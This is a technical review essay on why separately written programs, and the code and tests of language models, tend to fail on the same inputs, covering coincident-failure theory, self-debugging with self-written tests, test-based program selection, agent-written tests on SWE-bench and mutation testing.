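Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, at one university in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program to decide from a set of radar points whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each program.

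The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference solution. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

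Programs from different universities also failed together, so similar teaching at one university can't explain the shared failures. For example, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of those inputs too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

Mistakes found in only one program were often slips, such as typing y[i] instead of y[j], while shared mistakes tended to come from a gap in understanding. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

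About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later modelled the second possibility, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Similarly, when a model debugs its program with its own tests, the faults that remain could be mainly mistakes that the tests share.

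The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. It also doesn't show that extra versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, reports clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability to some degree, but no agreement on how much.

### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

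Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that authors' failures will coincide even if the authors never communicate, as long as some inputs are harder than others. Write θ(x) for the chance that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x. For two authors chosen independently, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

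P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from one input to another. The second equality is the definition of variance, rearranged. Since (E[θ])² is what independence predicts, the variance is exactly the amount by which joint failures exceed that prediction. It is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

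Suppose each author fails 1% of the time on 90% of inputs and 41% of the time on the other 10%, which are harder. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05. The probability that two authors both fail on the same input is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169, almost seven times the 0.0025 expected if their failures were independent. If one author fails on an input, there is an 82% chance that it is one of the harder ones, so the chance that the other author also fails on it rises from 5% to 34%.

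Extra versions can still help, but less than they would if versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When some inputs are harder than others, as in the example, reaching that rate takes seventeen versions. And if more than half of all authors fail on an input, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

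All of this describes the average over many pairs of authors, but two particular programs may have faults in completely different places.

### What a different method can change

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to authors who use different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If the chance of failure on an input is θ_A(x) with one method and θ_B(x) with the other, then

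P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, joint failures are rarer than under independence. In the example above, if each method instead had its own hard 10% of inputs, with no overlap, the joint failure rate would fall from 0.0169 to 0.0009, below the 0.0025 for independent failures. If the same 10% were hard for both methods, the rate would stay at 0.0169 and the second method would bring no benefit.

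The same reasoning applies to methods of finding faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) argue in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and how much they depend on each other. A mediocre technique that finds different faults can therefore add more than using the best technique a second time.

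*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an example with language models. The task description for one HumanEval problem doesn't say how to treat an empty word. The researchers collected ten formal specifications in each of two languages. Eight of the ten in one language followed one reading, while all ten in the other language followed a different reading. Someone using only one language would have seen strong agreement and might have thought the question was settled. The researchers found this case while examining results by hand, so it doesn't show how often changing the language helps.

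### From two programs to a program and a test

Working out the expected output for an input is much like writing a second program and running it on that input. The formula for two methods therefore also applies here, where θ_A is the chance that the program is wrong on x and θ_B is the chance that the expected output is wrong. If the word "distinct" is easy to overlook, both are more likely to be wrong on [3, 5, 5].

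When a program and a test's expected output are both wrong, the test still fails and reveals the fault unless the two wrong answers match. Eckhardt and Lee count these joint failures whether or not the answers match, so their formula gives an upper limit on how often the program and the expected output agree on a wrong answer.

Knight and Leveson ran every program on every input, but the tester also has to choose the inputs. It can therefore miss a fault even if it would have given the correct output for an input that triggers it. But a fault often affects many inputs, and the tester needs only one of them to detect it.

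The formula also assumes that the author and tester work separately. A model that can see its own code may copy a wrong answer from it, which can make errors coincide more often than uneven difficulty alone would. Testing in a fresh session without the code comes closer to meeting this assumption. θ(x) is then the chance that this particular model fails on x in a new attempt.

A single model's chance of failing on a given input may be close to 0 or 1. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Two attempts will both fail on 5% of inputs, the same rate as a single attempt, because every mistake recurs. If the model also gives the same wrong answer each time, comparing its answers with those from a fresh session will never expose a fault.

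### When a model makes the same mistake every time

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens with whole programs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B solve each task repeatedly, then checked whether each model's programs for a task gave the same outputs on all the official test inputs. The table shows the share of tasks on which all of GPT-4.1-mini's programs were wrong and behaved identically.

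| Attempts per task | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 24.1% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 19.6% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 11.1% | 32.4% |
| 25 | 3.0% | 8.5% | 26.4% |

The first row shows the failure rate for a single attempt. On MBPP, the model failed 24.1% of tasks on the first attempt, and on about a third of those it wrote an equivalent wrong program 25 times in a row. The proportion was similar on LiveCodeBench and about a quarter on HumanEval. On the remaining failed tasks, at least one other attempt behaved differently, so a fresh attempt had some chance of exposing the fault.

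One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, but the official tests expect the largest integer, ignoring numbers with a decimal point. Claude's reading is reasonable, and many programmers would probably share it. The benchmark counts this as the model's error, though the task description is mainly at fault.

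Richter and Papadakis also used deliberately vague task descriptions. On average, vagueness made a model's programs differ more. But on MBPP it also raised the share of tasks with identical wrong programs from 10% or 11% to between 23% and 55%, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness. It made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench. Its task descriptions include worked examples, and its problems are so hard that many of the repeated failures may have little to do with misreading.

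Systems that use disagreement between programs as a warning sign can miss errors that the programs share. In one simulation, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs for each ambiguous MBPP task and asked the user a question only if they differed. The questions raised the share of tasks it solved from 36% to 51%. But on 23% of the tasks, all ten programs were wrong in the same way, so the user received a wrong program without being asked anything.

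Models do not reliably identify ambiguous descriptions. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), only about half of the requirements that models flagged as ambiguous actually were.

Making a model's output more random reduces the problem only a little. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of identical wrong programs on MBPP from 15.1% to 10.3%.

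These experiments compare programs with each other, and the models did not have to supply expected outputs. Richter and Papadakis did, however, replace the official test inputs with 1,000 inputs generated from ones a model had written. On most of the vague task sets, this raised the rate of identical wrong programs by a few percent, because the generated inputs missed some of the differences between programs. On LiveCodeBench the rate fell by about half, so official inputs don't always distinguish programs better.

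Models also repeat wrong answers outside programming. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options. Bradley left out the passage that each question was about, so the model had too little information to know the answer. On three of the nine questions, it still chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

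### Errors that different models share

A different model might not make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 350 models, mostly using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both had answered wrongly.

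| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for whether the models came from the same company. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher (a typical difference between models), and 2.2 points higher when the models came from the same company. On HuggingFace, where the models' designs are public, company and design mattered more than accuracy.

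Comparing the models with random choice may make them look more alike than they are. Question writers usually include a tempting wrong option, which people would also choose more often than chance. The questions that accurate models still get wrong are probably the most misleading ones, or have a mistake in the answer key. Bradley looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right.

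We also can't infer from multiple-choice results how often a program and a test will agree on a wrong output. With only three wrong options, models will often pick the same one by luck. Two unrelated mistakes in calculating a program's output will rarely give the same number, so a match there more likely comes from a shared misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues also considered only questions that both models had got wrong, so their figures leave out how often two models fail on the same case.

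One of their experiments used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others, much as a model-written test uses the output the model expects. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

### Faults in code that many models miss

For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) selected 110 programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for HumanEval and MBPP tasks, all of which passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Other models then read each program, without writing tests, and flagged those they judged to have serious faults. A single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the programs on average. Eight readings together flagged 30%, but would have flagged about 60% if all the programs had been equally hard to judge. This shortfall is consistent with the model nearly always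 overlooking some faults.

Readings by other models caught more, but 32 of the 110 programs got past all forty readings by models from six families. Two models later rated these 32 cases and agreed that in 25 of them, the task description doesn't settle what the hidden tests require. One of the two raters was the agent that had run the study, so the ratings need an independent check. They are consistent with the findings of Richter and Papadakis, who name twelve MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of those twelve are among the tasks Dong's faulty programs were meant to solve.

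If the ratings are right, many of the errors that models share come from gaps in the task description. Another model reading the same description can't reliably fill those gaps, but a worked example or a question to the user might.

Repository reviews in *PROBE* show that models also find many of the same bugs. The benchmark consists of 2,457 bugs present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the old code repeatedly, and the number of runs in which it found a bug roughly measures how hard that bug is for Luna. Other models found only 5% of the bugs that Luna missed in all nine runs, but 87% of those it found every time. Picking bugs of the same types at random would have given figures between 12% and 17%. Bugs that are hard for one model therefore tend to be hard for the others.

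The best single run found only 21% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Most of the agents' other reports were real bugs too, according to a panel of models whose verdicts largely matched a human grader's. But even within one type of bug, separate runs by Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a kind of input that the program should support made up only 8% of the agents' findings but 18% of the fixes. Such an omission leaves no faulty line to notice, so a reader has to know what the program was supposed to do.

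The maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when someone looks at the output, while the agents worked mostly by reading code. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two groups used different methods, and each found bugs that the other tended to miss.

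## What self-written tests do for repair and selection

A model can use its own tests to decide whether to rewrite a program, or to choose among several programs it has written. In both cases the benefit depends on how often the tests are wrong, and on whether they are wrong in the same way as the code.

### The self-debugging loop

In self-debugging, a model revises its own program in response to feedback, usually from running it. With self-written tests, the loop works like this:

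1. The model reads the task description and writes a program.
2. It writes tests from the same description, each with an input and an expected output.
3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program on every input and compares the outputs with the expected ones.
4. If every test passes, or the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds, it ends and returns the current program.
5. Otherwise, the model reads the failures, revises the program and goes back to step 3.

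Nothing in this loop checks whether the tests are correct. A wrong test such as "[3, 5, 5] gives 5" can make the model rewrite a correct program, or end the loop early if a faulty program already returns 5. Only the rewrite makes the program worse than it was.

Write p for the share of first programs that are correct. One round of the loop changes that share by

(1 − p) × t × r − p × a × b,

where t is the share of faulty programs that fail a test, r is the share of those that the model then repairs, a is the share of correct programs that fail a test, and b is the share of those that the model then breaks. As an invented example, let t and r be 50%, a 30% and b 20%. If 90% of the first programs are correct, the loop repairs 2.5% of all programs and breaks 5.4%, so the model ends up worse off. If only 40% are correct, it repairs 15% and breaks 2.4%. The same tests can therefore do harm on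 easy tasks and help on hard ones, although on real hard tasks the tests would also be less accurate and the repairs less successful.

### Early systems had better feedback

Most of the early work on self-debugging didn't depend on self-written tests alone. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models some or all of the tests that came with a task and also had them explain their code line by line. This improved accuracy by up to 12% on MBPP and on translating C++ programs into Python. For database queries, which came without tests, the model explained its query and compared the explanation with the question, which improved accuracy by 2% to 3%.

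Reflexion, another system from 2023, did use self-written tests as feedback. But Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that Reflexion checked programs against the benchmark's hidden tests before repairing them. That check can prevent a wrong self-written test from triggering repairs to a correct program, but a model working on a new task has no hidden tests to use.

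Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing programs with using the same number of attempts to write new ones. Their models received the task's full test suite. A varied set of first attempts mattered more than repeated repair. On APPS problems, GPT-4 did 5% better with ten programs and one repair of each than with twenty new programs, but 3% worse with two programs and ten repairs of each than with 22 new ones.

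The tests in that experiment were correct, so the hard part was working out why the code failed. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the failures, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Weaker models also did better when a stronger model wrote the explanations.

### Replacing the official tests with the model's own

Chen, Tao and colleagues had four models from 2024 debug their programs without the official tests. Each model wrote ten tests per problem and then had two rounds to debug its program. In one version, the model learned only that its program had failed. In another, it also saw the failing input, the expected output and the program's output. The table shows the change in pass rate after two rounds, in percentage points, for basic exercises (HumanEval+) and contest problems (LiveCodeBench).

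| Task set and feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, official tests with details | +4.3 | +5.5 | +7.9 | +2.4 |
| HumanEval+, own tests, pass or fail only | −1.2 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| HumanEval+, own tests with details | −2.4 | −9.7 | −6.7 | −6.1 |
| HumanEval+, execution trace | +0.6 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, own tests, pass or fail only | +3.1 | 0.0 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
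| LiveCodeBench, own tests with details | +2.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | −3.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, execution trace | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

On HumanEval+, self-written tests made every model worse, while official tests made every model better. On LiveCodeBench only GPT-4o gained from its own tests.

False alarms explain much of this. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs on HumanEval were right, but with ten tests per problem, 41% of its test suites contained at least one wrong output. Only 12% of its first programs were faulty. Even if every faulty program had been paired with one of these suites, about 29% of the problems would still have had a correct program that failed an incorrect test. False alarms on HumanEval must therefore have outnumbered justified failures by more than two to one.

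Chen, Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for HumanEval and MBPP, where a failed test was more likely to come from a correct program than from a faulty one. They explain the better results on LiveCodeBench by the larger number of faulty programs there, which makes a failure more likely to be justified. (One sentence in the paper states the LiveCodeBench comparison the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

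The results by difficulty fit this explanation. With pass-or-fail feedback, GPT-4o's pass rate on medium LiveCodeBench problems rose from 33.1% to 41.1% after one round, but it hardly changed on easy ones. With detailed feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the easy problems fell from 93.1% to 85.5%.

More detailed test feedback usually made the results worse. When the test itself is wrong, feedback such as "expected 5, got 3" gives the model a specific wrong answer to match, whereas a model told only that its program failed has to reread the task and may conclude that the program was right.

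### Watching the program run

The trace rows in the table come from a version that leaves out the expected outputs. The system divides the program into short blocks of statements, runs it on an input from one of the model's tests, and shows the model the value of each variable before and after each block. The model gets no pass or fail result, so it has to judge from the task description and the trace whether the program is behaving correctly.

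This avoids using the tests' expected outputs, which are less reliable than their inputs. On HumanEval, 95% to 98% of the models' test inputs were valid, but only 85% to 90% of their expected outputs were right. In the running example, the trace would show the faulty program sorting [3, 5, 5] and picking the second 5. The model might then notice the problem, unless it always misreads the task that way.

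The gains from traces were small. On HumanEval+, 0.6 points is a single problem, and on LiveCodeBench three of the four models gained only two or three problems out of 450. The trace version mainly avoided the damage that wrong expected outputs caused. This may be partly because models that weren't shown a failed test left more of their programs unchanged, which helps when most of the programs are correct.

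### Repairing a program that is known to be faulty

False alarms of that kind can't occur in Bansal and colleagues' repair experiments, because all the programs in VIBEPASS are faulty and the models knew it. The experiments therefore measure whether a test helps guide a repair. The models repaired programs with no test, with a test they had just written, or with a test supplied from the benchmark's earlier test-writing task. The first row of the table gives the average pass@1 of 11 models, and the second gives the success rate on the programs for which both tests were valid and revealed the fault.

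| | No test | Self-written test | Supplied test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 58.6% | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| Both tests valid and revealing | 63.9% | 64.2% | 57.8% |

On average, models repaired programs best without any test. Only about 55% of the self-written tests and 56% of the supplied ones detected the fault. A test that misses the fault can lead the model to look in the wrong place, and one with a wrong expected output gives it the wrong target.

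The average also hides large differences between models. Three Gemini models lost 16 to 22 points when they wrote a test first, and they account for about three quarters of the overall drop. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about the same with and without a self-written test, and GPT-5 mini gained almost eight points.

When the self-written and supplied tests were both good, models did 6.4 points better with the self-written one. A supplied test shows that the program fails on some input, but the model still has to work out why. If it doesn't, it may patch that one case and leave the underlying fault. A model that has just written a test that exposes the fault has probably already worked out the cause. The paper gives a similar explanation, that self-written tests fit the model's own debugging better.

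However, each model had probably written the supplied tests itself, in a separate session. The share of these tests with correct outputs closely follows the model's own score on the earlier task. For example, it was 47% for Nemotron 3 Nano, which had scored 49%, and 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had also scored 80%. If the models did write the supplied tests, the experiment compares a test written during the repair with one written beforehand, and doesn't show how a model would do with tests from another model or a person.

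The self-written tests also hardly beat having no test, with 64.2% against 63.9%. The model had understood these bugs well enough to expose them twice, so it could probably have repaired many of them without a test. Harder bugs might give a different result, but a model would less often write a good test for those.

None of this is evidence against supplied tests that are known to be correct. In experiments by Chen, Tao and colleagues, official tests helped every model on HumanEval+, partly because they also determine when the repair loop stops.

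### Choosing among candidates by agreement

Instead of repairing one program, a model can write many and use its tests to choose among them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced the best-known method. The model writes a large number of programs and tests for the same task, and the system runs every program on every test. It puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group and scores each group by

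score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

The system then returns any program from the group with the highest score.

In the running example, suppose a model writes ten programs and ten tests. Seven tests use lists without ties, and every program passes those. The other three have a tie for the largest number, and their expected outputs may follow either reading of the task. The table shows one case in which the model usually accounts for the word "distinct" and one in which it usually doesn't.

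| | Programs that respect "distinct" | Tests they pass | Score | Programs that ignore it | Tests they pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usually notices | 6 | 9 | **54** | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Model usually misses it | 3 | 8 | 24 | 7 | 9 | **63** |

When the model usually notices the word, the method discards the faulty programs even though one of the tests is wrong. When the model usually misses it, the method picks a faulty program, and strong agreement supports the choice. Better tests alone wouldn't fix this, because the faulty programs outnumber the correct ones. They would still win by 49 to 30 if all three tests with ties had the right expected output.

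Counting programs as well as tests can prevent the selection of a faulty solution. In one real case, the task was to check that every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs mishandled numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 of the model's tests, while a group of 61 correct programs passed 218. The test counts alone would have favoured the faulty group, but multiplying them by the number of programs gave the correct group the higher score, 13,298 to 6,780.

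The method assumes, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues state, that the model produces programs and tests independently and that wrong programs rarely behave alike. The second assumption fails when the model misreads a task the same way in several programs. One HumanEval task is to sort a list in a direction that depends on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs that added up the whole list outranked three that correctly added only the first and last values.

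When one of OpenAI's early Codex models wrote tests to rank its own programs, it generated a correct program but didn't rank it first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The researchers attributed 20% of these cases to problems such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model not understanding the task. Even so, ranking programs this way raised the strongest Codex model's accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%.

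### Selection with newer models

In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran CodeT with seven newer but fairly small models, using ten programs per task. They compared it with their own method, which uses no generated tests. Their method first discards programs that fail the task's published examples. A solver then takes pairs of the remaining programs and searches for an input on which their outputs differ. Programs for which it finds no such input are grouped together, and the method returns a program from the largest group.

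In one LiveCodeBench problem, all ten programs passed the published examples. The solver found that two of them gave different answers for the list [0, 0, −1], and it eventually sorted the ten into four groups. The largest group had seven programs, all correct.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven models. The last column gives the share of tasks for which at least one of the ten programs was correct, which no selection method can exceed.

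| | One program at random | CodeT | Solver and published examples | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4% | 79.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.5% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.4% |

Self-written tests still help with selection, by four or five points on average, but the benefit varies a lot between models. On LiveCodeBench, CodeT raised Phi-4-reasoning from 73.3% to 83.4%, but Qwen3-14B only from 83.0% to 83.2%. These gains aren't directly comparable with those of 2022, when the models were much weaker on HumanEval and wrote a hundred programs per task.

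The solver's lead over CodeT seems to come entirely from the published examples. Without them, its accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, to slightly below CodeT's. Cho and colleagues don't describe using the examples as a filter for CodeT, which might gain as much from them. As in PGS, the examples help because they don't come from the model. Removing them roughly doubled the number of cases in which the largest group consisted mostly of wrong programs, from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench.

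*BACE* (2026) uses published examples in a similar way, in a system that revises programs and tests together. If a group of programs fails the examples, the system lowers its confidence in those programs and in the tests that agreed with them. Without this step, the code and tests can gradually converge on the same error.

### Whether agents' own tests help on SWE-bench

Coding agents have more freedom than the models in these experiments, because they can decide whether to write tests, run the project's existing ones or just try something out. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models used this freedom on SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality.

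Models that wrote tests more often didn't consistently solve more tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Comparing models this way can't show what the tests contributed, since the models differ in many other ways.

The researchers therefore changed the instructions for four of the models. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 not to.

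| Model | Instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction on almost every task, but its total did not change, because it solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had previously solved. We would expect this if the tests made no difference and luck decided the borderline tasks.

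The evidence is weaker for the models that were told to stop writing tests. Both solved fewer tasks, 22 fewer in total. Chance could easily produce that difference, but so could a real loss of two or three percentage points, and Chen, Peng and colleagues don't claim that the agents do equally well without tests. The models also didn't always follow the instruction, and when they did, they could still run the project's own tests or check something with a quick command. The experiment therefore measures the value of writing new test files and provides little evidence about the value of testing in general.

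Many of these files also did little testing. In the tasks Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files averaged about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. The other models' files also contained more print statements than checks. An agent that prints values uses the file to watch the program run, much like the models that received execution traces. It doesn't have to state an expected output in advance, but it has to notice a wrong value when it sees one.

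### How good the agents' tests are

When an agent does write a real test for a reported issue, the test often fails to reproduce the problem. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) examined two systems running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o: SWE-agent, in which the model chooses its own steps, and Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence. Their tests triggered the reported bug 41% to 57% of the time.

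In the same study, SWE-agent's patch passed the agent's own test but failed the official ones on 17% to 26% of the tasks it patched. For Agentless, the figure was 4% to 5%. These percentages are out of all patched tasks, including those where the patch failed the agent's own test, so the share of wrong patches among those that passed it must be higher. Agentless also passed its own tests less often, which partly explains its lower figure. Newer models probably do better on both measures, but the study doesn't cover them.

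Trying again doesn't always produce a working test. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate up to 40 tests for each of 50 issues, at several levels of randomness. For 11 issues, no test reproduced the bug, and the researchers attributed this to vague issue descriptions. Telling the model which files and functions were probably involved helped more, raising the number of successful tests from 614 to 697 out of 1,500.

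*REAgent* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a test has to detect the bug and not just trigger it. Only 13% of the tests from a simple prompt met it. The paper's own system, which first works out the requirements behind an issue, reached 23% to 46%. More than half of its tests still failed this standard, but the paper reports that such tests can substantially improve the final patches.

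The clearest gains on SWE-bench-style tasks come from tests that the agent didn't write. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), researchers picked out the few existing project tests relevant to each issue. Giving these tests to SWE-agent and Trae-agent raised the share of issues they resolved by 8.0% to 9.4%. For Agentless, the share rose by 2.4% to 4.1% with the selected tests alone, and by 9.4% to 12.9% when researchers added tests from Otter, a separate test generator.

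## Mutation testing as a measure of a test suite

An agent that has written tests rarely has a known bug to try them on, so it can't directly measure how many bugs they would catch. Mutation testing gets around this by planting bugs. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. A mutant that passes every test survives, and it usually points to something the tests don't check.

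### Four mutants of one program

Here is a correct program for the running example, written in Python:

```
values = sorted(set(numbers))
if len(values) < 2:
    return None
return values[-2]
```

The program removes duplicates, sorts the remaining values, and returns the second-to-last one, or nothing if fewer than two remain. The table shows what the program and four mutants return for three inputs, with differences from the original in bold.

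| Program | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 5, 5] | [5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | nothing |
| Keeps duplicates: `sorted(numbers)` | 2 | **5** | nothing |
| Looser length check: `len(values) < 1` | 2 | 3 | **crash** |
| Returns the largest value: `values[-1]` | **3** | **5** | nothing |
| Rewritten length check: `len(values) <= 1` | 2 | 3 | nothing |

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original on every input, because a whole number is below 2 whenever it is at most 1. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the mutation score leaves it out:

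mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The test "[1, 2, 3] gives 2" runs the program's main path but kills only the mutant that returns the largest value, so it scores 1/3. Adding "[3, 5, 5] gives 3" kills the mutant that keeps duplicates, and adding "[5] gives nothing" kills the one with the looser length check, raising the score to 3/3.

The inputs [1, 2, 3] and [5] are enough for full line and branch coverage, but their mutation score is only 2/3. The surviving mutant keeps duplicates, ignoring the requirement for distinct values. Unlike coverage, the mutation score also depends on what the tests check. A test of a weak property, such as "the result appears in the list", runs the same code but can't kill this mutant.

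In practice nobody knows exactly how many mutants are equivalent, because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Many studies divide by all the mutants, including the equivalent ones. The three tests above would then score 3/4, and no further test could raise that score.

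Mutation testing also takes a lot of computation. Measuring coverage takes only one run of the tests, but *Mutation Analysis with Execution Taints* (2024) points out that mutation testing can need a separate run for every mutant. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Google's system shows developers only one mutant per line, partly because evaluating all of them would take too much computation.

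### When the original program is wrong

The mutants above came from a correct program. In self-testing, the model has only its own program, which may contain the fault the tests are supposed to find.

Suppose that program is the faulty one from the running example, which doesn't remove duplicates. A tool might produce three mutants: one that skips the sorting, one that returns the largest item and one that returns the third largest. The single test "[3, 1, 2] gives 2" kills all three and scores 100%, even though it misses the fault. Adding the wrong test "[3, 5, 5] gives 5" leaves the score at 100%.

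Mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original program, so the model would have to remove the correct test, "[3, 5, 5] gives 3", before calculating the score. No mutant drops the step that removes duplicates, because the original program never had it. A mutant could conceivably add that step and become correct, but the wrong test would then kill it, and the score would count that as a success.

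A high mutation score means that the tests closely describe what the program does, which is valuable if the program is right. But if the program is based on a misreading of the task, and the tests' expected outputs came from the code, the score rises as the tests describe that misreading more accurately.

### Whether mutants resemble real mistakes

Most real bugs are more complicated than a changed operator, so mutation testing relies on the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests that detect simple faults will also detect most complex ones. It also relies on the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes reasonably imitate their mistakes.

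*The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) describes a standard way to test whether mutants are coupled to a real bug. Researchers take a developer's test that exposes the bug and run the mutants against the test suite with and without it. Mutants killed only when that test is included are coupled to the bug. Someone writing tests to kill those mutants would have a good chance of exposing the bug too.

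The hypothesis holds up fairly well for bugs made by people. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses an earlier classification of 357 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Of these, 262 (73%) were coupled to mutants, 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and 63 were not coupled to mutants at all. Mutants written by language models may do better. Kiele and colleagues cite a study in which they detected real faults at 1.8 times the rate of mutants produced by fixed rules.

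It is less clear that mutants resemble the mistakes models make. Some mistakes are small changes to a correct program. If a model reads "at most n" as "less than n", it makes a mistake that any mutation tool would produce, and leaving out the step that removes duplicates is a similarly small change. But a model that solves the wrong problem may write competent code that is many changes away from a correct program.

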